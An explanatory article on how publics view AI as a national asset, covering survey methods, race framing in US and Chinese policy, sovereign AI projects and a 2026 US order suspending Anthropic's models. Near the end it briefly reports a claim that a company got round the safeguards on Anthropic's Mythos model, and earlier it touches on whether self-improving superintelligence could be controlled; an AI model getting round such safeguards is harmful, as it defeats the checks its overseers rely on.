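# Public attitudes to AI as a national asset: defence, rivalry between countries, and support for national or international governance

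## What does it mean to treat AI as a national asset, and how is opinion on it measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with uses across the economy and in war. Many governments and companies describe the most advanced AI systems as a national asset, something a country must have, or have more of than its rivals, to stay safe and prosperous. Researchers study public opinion on this description mainly through surveys and experiments built into them. The results are easy to misread because the description combines several claims, and few people have a settled opinion on any of them.

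### Four claims that debate runs together

The idea of AI as a national asset combines four claims: that AI is useful for defence, that one's country must lead in AI, that it must own its AI, and that it must hold back its rivals. A person can accept one of these claims and reject another.

A Danish army planner might want software to sort satellite images. She thinks AI is useful for defence, but she doesn't think Denmark must lead the world in it, and she would be happy with a good American product. A Swiss official might want his country to own the AI it uses for tax records. He would insist that the records stay on Swiss computers and that no foreign supplier could switch off the model, but he would accept a model two years behind the best. A human-rights campaigner might want to stop sales of AI chips to a government that would use them for surveillance, while opposing any use of AI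 by her own country's army.

Leading and holding rivals back are the pair that people confuse most easily, and here there is a real case. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, telling a US Senate subcommittee that it had to balance national security considerations against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area". On that reasoning, limits meant to keep technology out of the wrong hands can cost a country some of its own lead, so someone who cares most about leading may oppose them. (Nvidia, of course, also earns money from the sales.)

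A poll that finds wide agreement with one of these claims is therefore weak evidence about the other three.

### The vocabulary

AI nationalism is the view that a country's interests and identity require it to own, lead in or control advanced AI. This is a stronger view than thinking AI is useful to an army. The investor Ian Hogarth coined the term in a 2018 essay about tensions between countries, and Leach extends it to talk that presents the technology as an expression of national values. In the six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 that Leach analysed, one company head warned senators against China's "state-driven" way of regulating, and Senator Chris Coons asked how to promote AI that strengthens open markets and democracy. Identity matters here as much as interest, because a listener can come to see a strict rule as foreign before anyone has discussed what it would do.

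Race framing means describing AI development as a contest that one country will win. People who dislike the race also describe it this way. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI is not a specific weapon system, but they accept that a wider technology race could include an arms race in military applications.

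Sovereign AI means AI models, data or computing that a country controls itself rather than rents from abroad. This control can be partial, as when a government holds its own data and runs its own model on chips that only a foreign company can supply.

In international relations theory, securitisation means presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. As Guo and Zhang (2026) summarise it in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, an issue becomes a security matter when somebody successfully frames it as an existential threat. A minister who declares that a rival's lead in AI endangers the nation's survival, and that data centres must therefore be built without the usual planning hearings, is making a securitising move. It succeeds only if an audience, such as the public, accepts it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that policymakers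 have already accepted this framing of AI, and that once they equate leadership in AI with national security, ordinary choices about regulation become "binary questions of national survival". Whether voters agree is a separate empirical question.

### Why answers move with the wording

Most people have never had to decide what they think about AI as a national asset. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) makes this point about military AI, which it defines as AI that armed forces develop or use for any purpose, from logistics to weapons. People encounter it only indirectly, so they judge it by mental shortcuts and whatever beliefs come to mind. The same surely holds for chip exports or sovereign computing.

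When interviewers invite people to talk through a standard policy question, people regularly raise considerations on both sides. Political scientists argue that a short survey answer depends on which of those considerations a person is thinking of at that moment, and that the question itself brings some of them to mind. A framing effect is a change in expressed opinion caused by which considerations a message stresses. The same person can therefore give answers on both sides without lying or being confused.

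Question wording can change poll results substantially. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a January 2002 poll that asked half its sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy. 52% chose domestic policy and 34% chose foreign policy. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and 33% chose domestic policy while 52% chose the war on terrorism. Naming a threat instead of an abstract category reversed the result. Naming China instead of "other countries" in a question about AI may have a similar effect.

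Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, found that answers to survey questions about AI can vary greatly with small differences in terminology or with the time horizon mentioned. They also found no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI. An apparent trend pieced together from different polls may therefore reflect only differences between their questions.

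Translation can also make survey answers harder to compare. Guo and Zhang treat the Chinese word *anquan* as covering both technical safety and national security. A Chinese respondent who supports AI *anquan* and an American who supports AI safety may therefore mean different things, even if they give the same answer.

### Who answers, and how precisely

A probability panel is a group of survey-takers recruited by random sampling, in the United States often from a postal list of home addresses. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, many of whom sign up through advertisements or websites that offer rewards. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three samples of each kind, totalling 29,937 US adults, who answered the same questionnaire in mid-2021. It checked their answers against 28 benchmarks from high-quality government data.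 The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability samples and 5.8 for the opt-in samples.

Much of the opt-in error seems to come from people who click through surveys for the reward and usually answer yes. About 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least ten of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. If a poll asks "Should our country lead the world in AI?", their yes answers count as support.

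Opt-in polls can still be useful. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling says that opt-in and probability samples may give similar results for the opinion of all adults, even though Pew runs a probability panel and has a stake in the comparison. Opt-in samples go badly wrong on young adults and rare behaviours. So an opt-in poll's figure for a whole country deserves more trust than its figure for what under-30s think of military AI.

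Chatbots that fill in surveys are a newer worry, and so far the problem seems to vary by survey company. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study of 13 companies. The study flagged text that a human probably did not write in fewer than 1% of some 4,800 responses from 12 of the companies, and in about 16% of 400 responses from the other. Prolific, a survey research company, funded the study and built the detection tool.

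The margin of error measures only how far a result may stray because of which people the pollster happened to draw. For a simple random sample and an answer near 50%, it is roughly 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents, in percentage points. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives a margin of plus or minus 3 points for a sample of 1,067 people and 8 points for a subgroup of 160. The margin for the gap between two answers in the same poll is about twice as large. If 48% of a 1,067-person sample prefer national rules for AI and 43% prefer international ones, the 5-point lead is smaller than the 6-point margin for the gap, so the poll has not shown which is more popular. When two countries are compared using 1,067 respondents each, a difference of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance.

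The margin of error does not account for bad wording or a skewed sample. It also assumes random selection, and a large number of volunteers does not meet that assumption. PBS's *your guide to understanding polls* notes that opt-in polls may therefore come without a margin of error.

### Agreement is cheap

Many surveys ask people whether they agree or disagree with a statement. Some respondents, more often those with less education or information, tend to agree regardless of the statement, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Pew Research Center recommends offering a choice between two statements instead.

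Statements that describe something desirable pose a deeper problem, because people can agree with two of them without considering whether they conflict. Someone can agree that their country should lead in AI and also that AI needs strict safety rules, though the two might conflict. A trade-off question makes people choose between them. Mentioning a downside can also change answers. In January 2003, before the Iraq war, Pew found that 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but support was 43% when the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties".

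Trade-off questions about AI can build in a disputed premise. Asking people to choose between safety rules and a lead over China assumes that their country can't have both. That is one side's position in the policy debate, and respondents who think careful rules would help their country have no answer that fits their view. The results show what people would choose if the premise were true, but not whether they believe it.

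### Experiments inside surveys

Researchers test whether a message changes opinion by randomly choosing who sees which version of it. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that this lets researchers attribute differences between the groups' answers to the version each group saw. If 500 people read that a rival is about to overtake their country in AI, another 500 read nothing, and support for looser rules is 57% in the first group and 50% in the second, the framing effect is 7 points, just outside a margin of error of about 6. An ordinary survey could show only that people who worry about rivals also tend to want looser rules, not whether one attitude caused the other or something else caused both.

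Even a clean experiment usually measures opinion minutes after one message, with nobody arguing back. Politics is noisier.

A conjoint experiment varies several features of a proposal at once. Researchers set the features at random, respondents choose between two proposals, and the pattern of choices shows how much each feature matters to them. In the invented example below, 1,000 people each make one choice, so they see 2,000 proposals and pick 1,000. The proposals vary in who oversees AI and whether the country stays ahead of its rival.

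| Proposal | Times shown | Times chosen | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| National agency, country stays ahead | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| International body, country stays ahead | 500 | 320 | 64% |
| National agency, country falls a year behind | 500 | 180 | 36% |
| International body, country falls a year behind | 500 | 200 | 40% |

The marginal mean of a feature is the share of proposals with that feature that people chose, averaged over all the other features. For staying ahead it is 620 out of 1,000, or 62%, and for falling behind it is 38%. International oversight gets 52% and national oversight 48%. Because every choice has one winner and one loser, a feature with no effect would get 50%. Staying ahead therefore matters a lot to these imaginary people, while their small preference for an international body could be chance. The results might be quite different if the proposals said "a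 month behind" instead of "a year behind", because a conjoint only measures preferences among the options its designers wrote down.

Instead of a marginal mean, many studies report an effect, which is the difference a feature makes compared with some baseline (here 62 minus 38, or 24 points). *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) showed that effects work for the whole sample but can mislead when a study compares groups. For example, two parties' voters might both choose proposals with an international body 50% of the time, while the first party's voters choose proposals with no oversight 50% of the time and the second's 35%. With "no oversight" as the baseline, the international body has an effect of zero among the first party's voters and 15 points among the second's, even though both groups like it equally well. Marginal means avoid this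 problem because the figure for the international body is 50% in both groups.

Averages from conjoint experiments do not show what a majority wants, as Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) argue in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* Suppose 400 people out of 1,000 always choose an international body, whatever else is on offer. The other 600 mildly prefer a national agency, but they decide mostly on other grounds and pick it only 55% of the time. The international body then wins 670 of 1,000 direct contests, although most people prefer the national agency, because the minority's preference is much stronger.

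### Permission and constraint

The intensity of public opinion also determines how it affects policy. Jungherr and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. In a "permissive consensus", the public broadly goes along and leaves officials free to act. Opinion can also constrain officials, when campaigners turn public unease into pressure that makes a particular policy harder to pursue.

Percentages alone do not show whether public opinion merely permits a policy or constrains the government. If 60% of people approve of AI for sorting satellite images but none of them would change their vote over it, ministers have little more than permission. If 25% would stop supporting the government over a weapon that chooses its own human targets, that minority may constrain it more than the 60% encourage it. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to ask how much people care or what they would give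 up, and many surveys on AI include neither question.

Surveys that find no opposition do not prove that public opinion sets no limits. *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, by the political scientist John Zaller, is the standard account of how elites shape the opinions people give in surveys. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller later conceded that the book had understated the force of opinions that elites cannot easily shape and that citizens may be unable to put into words in a survey. A public that seems to permit almost anything in an AI race may have limits that pollsters have not yet asked about.

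## How did AI come to be described as a race between nations?

Governments were already competing over AI when Hogarth named the competition in *AI Nationalism* in June 2018. He expected machine learning to unsettle relations between countries in three ways. The country that invested in it most effectively might end up the richest. The country that invested earliest might gain military supremacy, through autonomous weapons and better tools for cyberattack. And AI that sped up research in general could give one country inventions that nobody else had, such as a working fusion reactor. Hogarth thought this last effect might be the most destabilising.

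Hogarth listed nine things a government could do to advance its interests in AI, starting with the most common. The list began with paying for research, moved on to blocking foreign takeovers, investment and partnerships, and ended with nationalising AI companies outright. He expected governments to use the measures near the bottom of the list much more, and some had already begun. In January 2018 France announced that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need its government's approval, and in March President Trump blocked the takeover of Qualcomm, an American chip maker. Hogarth wondered whether Britain should buy back DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had acquired in 2014 for £400 million.

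Hogarth used "arms race" mostly as a figure of speech for a contest in which the value of what a country builds depends partly on being ahead of somebody else. That contest includes a smaller one over actual weapons. He disliked what he was predicting, and called nationalism "a dangerous path". He hoped that AI would one day be a global public good, like GPS, under a non-profit body that he imagined as a cross between Wikipedia and the United Nations. In the meantime he favoured a defensive "AI patriotism" for smaller countries, an idea that reappears in today's sovereign AI programmes.

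The idea of a contest spread more widely than the hope did. Within a year, the New Statesman (2019) reported Hogarth's prediction alongside a claim by Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, that the United States and China were locked in an AI arms race. In 2021 a US government commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, concluded that "we must win the AI competition". An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, treats the commission's report as the epitome of AI nationalism.

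### What senators heard

Congress took up the idea in some of its earliest debates on regulating AI. Leach studied the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then used thematic analysis, grouping passages of testimony into themes, to identify shared understandings of AI. She found three. Witnesses and senators assumed that AI would bring enormous benefits and that nobody could stop its development, and they linked it to the nation in ways that Leach calls AI nationalism.

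Leach's concept of AI nationalism covers national values as well as interests. On this view, light regulation is the American approach. Senator Amy Klobuchar spoke of the "American way of putting things in place", and Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules that govern particular uses of AI but not the technology itself.

Some examples fit less well than others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators that a new law shouldn't stop innovation at smaller companies. Leach reads this as an appeal to the American dream, but a start-up in another country could make the same argument.

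Leach also noticed a contradiction in how witnesses described AI, as both unstoppable and so fragile that strict rules could stall it. Race framing reconciles the two claims by treating AI development as inevitable somewhere, whatever Congress does, so that strict American rules would only determine where it happens.

The study shows that senators used this language, but not how prominent it was in the hearings or whether it affected any bill. Leach doesn't count how often each theme came up, and she chose her quotations to illustrate the themes. Her totals also conflict. She counts 21 witnesses when she explains her method, but later says that ten of sixteen participants came from the technology industry, so the industry's share was either about 48% or about 63%. Still, the senators she quotes on AI nationalism are all Democrats, which suggests that the framing did not originate with Republicans.

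### What companies used the race for

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, calling its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. His administration then invited comments on a new AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, quotes several replies in which companies describe much the same contest but ask for different things.

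| Company | How it described the contest | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | A voluntary partnership with the federal government, and relief from a patchwork of state rules |
| Google | A "global AI competition" that policy decisions will settle | Federal law that overrides state laws on the most advanced models |
| Anthropic | China is building powerful AI with both civilian and military uses | Fewer barriers to rapid deployment, more energy, and federal capacity to assess powerful AI systems |

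The last item in Anthropic's row matters to the argument about who benefits from describing AI as a race, because a company can cite a rival's progress to argue for closer government scrutiny of AI as well as for less intervention.

Politicians mostly used the idea of a race to argue for less regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style regulation. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A year later Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, credited Vance with trying to shift the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

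In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that the plan made 103 recommendations on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security, and presented the United States as being in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Hogarth's nine policies were mostly ways to fund AI companies or shield them from foreigners, while the Trump administration put more emphasis on removing American rules.

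It also brought AI further into the armed forces and moved it away from international bodies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security lists agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their systems on the military's classified networks. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Kratsios spoke at the summit about rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty". By then American officials were making all four claims that make up the idea of AI as a national asset, often in the same speech.

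### The same word in three sets of rules

Guo and Zhang compared official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025, to see what each government means by words such as "safety". The texts included the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

Their method, semantic network analysis, treats words as points and links those that tend to occur near each other. A program moves a 15-word window along the text and records which words appear in it together. It then scores each pair by how much more often the two words appear together than expected by chance. A score of 0 means they appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means neither word ever appears without the other. Suppose "safety" and "health" each appear in 10% of the windows. By chance, they would appear together in 1%. If they actually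 appear together in 5%, their score is ln(5) divided by ln(20), or about 0.54.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words closest to "safety" | health (0.52), security (0.32) | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) |
| How close "security" is | 0.32 | 0.15 | the same word, *anquan* |
| Word with the most links | high-risk | risk | *anquan* |
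| What the rules treat AI as | a product to certify | a system to make reliable | a service that must not disturb social order |

In the EU, safety means roughly what it means for a medical device. The product shouldn't hurt anyone, and an official body checks the paperwork before it goes on sale. In the American texts, safety is closer to an engineering measure of whether the system keeps working under strain. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, is tied most closely to public order. Two governments could therefore sign a pledge on AI safety and each keep it without doing what the other expected. Guo and Zhang conclude that rivalry alone can't explain why international rules are so hard to agree on, because the governments are not regulating the same thing.

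The European result looks well supported, but the American one is weak. A word that occurs once falls into 15 overlapping windows, and "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15 windows of the American texts, so the finding seems to depend on a single mention of each. By contrast, "health" occurs at least 65 times in the European texts, and "stability" at least nine times in the Chinese ones. The published scores also imply that the American texts totalled only about 2,000 words after cleaning. The only American document Guo and Zhang name is the order that Trump has since rescinded.

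Guo and Zhang list the twenty words closest to "safety" in each of the three sets of texts, and none of the sixty is about rivals, leadership or winning. This is a narrow test, since a document can discuss rivals in one chapter and safety in another. But the result is consistent with officials talking about the race in hearings, speeches and strategies, while the detailed rules deal with certificates, reliability and filings.

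### China's two ways of describing AI

China's leaders describe AI differently at home and abroad. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI was a strategic technology and that China had to master high-end chips and basic software. He also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". He had used similar language in 2018, when he told the Politburo that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In early 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in *People's Daily* that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers".

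Much of this is about self-reliance, or not depending on chips and software that the United States can cut off. A government can pursue self-reliance without needing to be first.

Abroad, Chinese officials present AI as something every country has a right to. At a British summit on AI safety in November 2023, vice minister Wu Zhaohui said that all countries, whatever their size, had equal rights to develop and use AI, and he called for open-source systems that anyone could use. A few months earlier, China's ambassador to the UN had accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and building exclusive clubs. This sounds closer to Hogarth's global public good than anything in the Action Plan does. It also suits China, because an equal right to develop AI is an argument against American limits on chip sales. Abiri similarly reads China's official position on global governance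 as support for broad principles combined with a warning against any framework that might contain China's progress.

The AI race may also have loosened some Chinese rules. When China's regulators issued their rules for generative AI in July 2023, they dropped two requirements from the draft: that companies get a licence before release, and that everything a system generates be true. They kept security assessments, the registration of algorithms and the demand that AI uphold "core socialist values". If the idea of a race shaped this decision, it removed procedural hurdles but not political control. Abiri admits that the evidence is circumstantial, because outsiders can't see how Beijing makes such decisions.

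### Critics of the race story

Abiri argues against describing AI as a race because rules start to look like threats to national survival once officials equate leadership in AI with national security. Even a requirement to test, before release, whether a model could help someone make bioweapons can then seem unpatriotic. Companies that want few rules and politicians who want a simple story both benefit from the race framing, so they repeat it. Rival governments hear them and loosen their own rules, or refuse international limits that might bind them more than others. This leaves every country less protected, without giving any of them a lasting lead.

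Abiri then accepts the goal of national security and asks whether giving up regulation would serve it. He calls this bargain the Regulation Sacrifice, and argues that it makes sense only if three things are true:

1. A lead won by moving fast lasts long enough to matter.
2. Safety rules cost enough time to affect who leads.
3. Being first adds more security than hasty, lightly supervised release takes away.

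He cites the gap between the best American and Chinese models as evidence against the first. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous answers is better, the American lead shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. It shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, and private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI.

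These figures are nearly two years old, which is a long time in AI. If a lead can shrink that fast, it isn't worth weakening safety rules to get one. But Abiri's best evidence against a lasting lead is also good evidence that the rivalry is real, because a country that closes most of a gap in 13 months is plainly a serious competitor.

The second condition is harder to test. Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, but much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and its findings may not apply to AI. On the third condition, he argues that rivals would have the same dangerous capabilities within months, while the harm from releasing them carelessly might be permanent.

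People who believe in the race answer the first point with what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. It concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. According to the doctrine, once AI can do most AI research, the leading country's systems will improve themselves faster than the follower's, so a small lead will grow. The leader will then use its AI to design weapons and defences until it can disable its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear forces, with little loss to itself. If this is right, a lead of a few months could decide the outcome, and the race really would be about survival.

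The disagreement is largely about whether automated research makes leads grow. The Chatbot Arena figures can't settle that, because they come from a period when people still did most of the research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of such a feedback loop may already be visible, now that AI agents write so much of the code for new AI. They still oppose racing, arguing that the United States might lose and that fear of a sudden shift in power could start a war. The dominance doctrine also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence can control it, and building it first would bring no advantage if nobody could.

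### Is China running the same race?

Another objection is that China may not be racing. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". On this account, some of them sincerely believe the story, and others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't dismiss the logic of the race, though, and Amadori and colleagues quote him as finding it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader make its advantage permanent.

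Rendall and colleagues see in AI neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The Trump administration has also repeatedly relaxed its chip controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which seems inconsistent with a race for national survival.

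The public statements are weaker evidence than they seem, because a government could race in secret. There are also some signs of a race. For example, Alibaba's chief executive has called artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) his company's primary objective.

The critics are most convincing when they keep their claim narrow. Xi's speeches leave little doubt that China wants its own chips and software and a leading position in AI, and American officials have good reason to care about the consequences for defence and intelligence. But it doesn't follow that Beijing is rushing to build superintelligence, or that an American testing rule would let China win. Describing AI as a race blurs this difference and could also help to start one. Rendall and colleagues warn that if Chinese leaders come to believe Washington is racing for permanent dominance, they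 may feel compelled to join in.

### September 2026: an accord, a new name and calls to slow down

On 29 September 2026 Trump brought technology leaders to the White House to sign a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it mentions future laws only vaguely. It followed a series of alarming safety failures at AI companies, and the signatories were clearly paying some attention to the risks. But the accord resembles the voluntary arrangement with the federal government that OpenAI had asked for 18 months earlier, which is largely what Abiri's argument would predict.

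The same day, Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) points out that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" more than two months later. The new name also complicates polling, because AI companies use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, while the government now applies it to ordinary software as well. If a survey asks Americans whether their country should lead in super intelligence, some may think of a chatbot and others of the hypothetical system.

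Meanwhile, some of the people who build AI had begun to call for slower development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the clearest case. In 2023 he told senators that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values". By September 2026 he was, according to Basu, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing the most advanced AI. He signed the accord anyway, telling reporters it was only "a start".

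This may be less of a reversal than it seems. In 2024 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could later "cash in" part of it to take extra time on safety. Someone who accepts this argument can support racing now and slowing down near the end. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work, because China would have to let America pull ahead, and the American government would have to want to use its lead for safety. That September, Trump summed up his view as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

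A slowdown that bound every company and country would avoid this difficulty, because nobody would lose their place by complying. A company leader can therefore fear China and still want everyone to slow down. Slowing everyone is a very different policy from slowing only rivals, and Meta's leaders have stressed different dangers. In August 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it was important to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". By December its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was warning that humanity would struggle to control AI that improves itself without limits, whichever country it comes from.

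## Why do other countries want AI of their own, and do their publics agree?

Few governments outside the United States and China expect to build the world's best AI. Chatham House, a London think tank that compared national AI strategies, found only those two trying to dominate the most advanced systems. Elsewhere, AI nationalism mostly takes the form of sovereign AI, where a government seeks ownership of AI and can accept that other countries will stay ahead. Even South Korea, one of the more ambitious countries, aims only to join the top three AI powers, according to its National AI Strategy Committee's *Republic of Korea AI Action Plan* (2026). It could reach that goal without overtaking the United States or China.

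### Four motives

Governments give roughly four reasons for wanting their own AI: defence, dependence on foreign suppliers, language and culture, and industry. Tanabe (2025), a Japanese report on sovereign AI for the Daiwa Institute of Research, gives much the same list.

Chatham House finds the defence motive strongest in countries such as Israel, which invests in military robotics and autonomous warfare. Britain's 2025 defence review also treats advanced AI as essential to future forces. But British planners expect to rely partly on others for computing power, which they divide into three tiers: what the state owns or allocates, what private companies run in Britain, and what foreign partners supply from abroad.

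Worries about dependence were at first mostly about data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities compel companies based in the United States to hand over data they store abroad. In November 2025 a Canadian government paper warned that such laws put Canada's control of its own data at risk. Chinese law raises similar fears because it requires companies that store data in China to give the state access.

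The cultural motive arises because models learn mostly from the most plentiful text, so they work poorly in small languages. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI models cater to local languages, and Spain's Alia works in Catalan, Valencian, Galician and Basque. The same motive can extend to censorship, because a government that censors its press will also want to control what a chatbot tells its citizens.

Finally, many governments want AI for its economic benefits. Vietnam hopes to be among the top four countries in South-East Asia for AI research and applications by 2030, and Japan hopes that AI will make up for its shrinking workforce.

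These motives lead to different needs. An army needs a model that runs on a closed network. A regional government that wants AI to work well in Basque needs good Basque text to train it on, and might not care who made the chips. A car maker may do best with cheap access to the strongest foreign model. The term "sovereign AI" covers all three, which helps explain why so many governments can support it.

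### What governments have built

A country can seek control over AI chips, the data centres that house them, the models that run on them, and the data used to train those models. The chips are the hardest to own. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) note that Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips. They put about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States and 15% in China, which leaves roughly 10% for all other countries.

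The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed projects that aim to make a country more self-reliant in AI. The index contained one project in January 2023. By the middle of 2026, version 2.0 contained 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Governments started 41 of them in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024. Ten countries joined the index in those six months, all of them low- or middle-income, including Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay.

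About 40% of the countries have only one project, while ten countries account for nearly 40% of all projects, an average of about seven each. India has the most, with 11. The index counts projects, not spending, so a national supercomputer and a modest set of training texts each count as one. It also includes some projects that aren't running yet.

Governments mostly build data centres or buy access to computing power. These projects made up 80% of new projects in the first half of 2026, while data projects made up 5%. Only a handful of places, such as India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan, have working programmes for all three of computing, models and data. Even these programmes don't make them self-sufficient, since having a data centre doesn't mean being able to make its chips.

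### What makes a model national?

Most of the tracked model projects that disclose their starting point began with a foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The national team then fine-tunes the model by training it further on local material. Three-fifths of these foreign models are American, and Meta's Llama is the most common. Chinese models were rarely used before 2025 but now underlie projects in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

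Such a model gives Indonesia some independence from the American developer, because Meta can't switch off a copy of Llama that sits on a computer in Jakarta. But the Indonesian government still depends on Meta, or another developer, for the next version, and the model keeps whatever tendencies it picked up in its original training. Whether a model counts as national therefore depends on which of these risks worries the government.

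| Arrangement | What the country controls | What foreigners could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign model used over the internet | Very little | Cut off access at once |
| Foreign company's service in a local data centre | Where the data sits | Switch off the service, or demand the data under their own law |
| Adapted open-weight model on the country's own machines | Its copy of the model, and its data | Stop publishing new versions, or stop selling chips |
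| Model trained from scratch on the country's own machines | Also the training data and design | Stop selling chips |

Governments are most likely to fool themselves about the second row. Song and colleagues warn that technology companies now sell "sovereignty as a service", using local clouds and legal arrangements that make countries look autonomous while making them more dependent.

A growing number of countries are choosing the option in the last row, training a model from scratch. About 40% of the model projects in the CNAS index now do this, the highest share so far, and CNAS attributes the rise to fear of being cut off. All of these models lag far behind the most advanced ones. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

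A weaker model can still be good enough for a particular job. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that it does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. This shows that for some official work a government can keep its documents in the country and lose little quality. It isn't evidence that Swiss AI has caught up, because Scout is far from the best American model.

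### Eighteen days without Fable

In June 2026 a US government order cut Europeans off from two American AI models, a threat they had discussed for years. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted organisations working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June the government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its other models stayed available.

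The government said its concern was security. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said that another company claimed to have got round the safeguards on Mythos. The official said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The model, the official said, had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic replied that the reported method had turned up only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

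The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. It had already let a set of American organisations return to Mythos on 26 June, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Public access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

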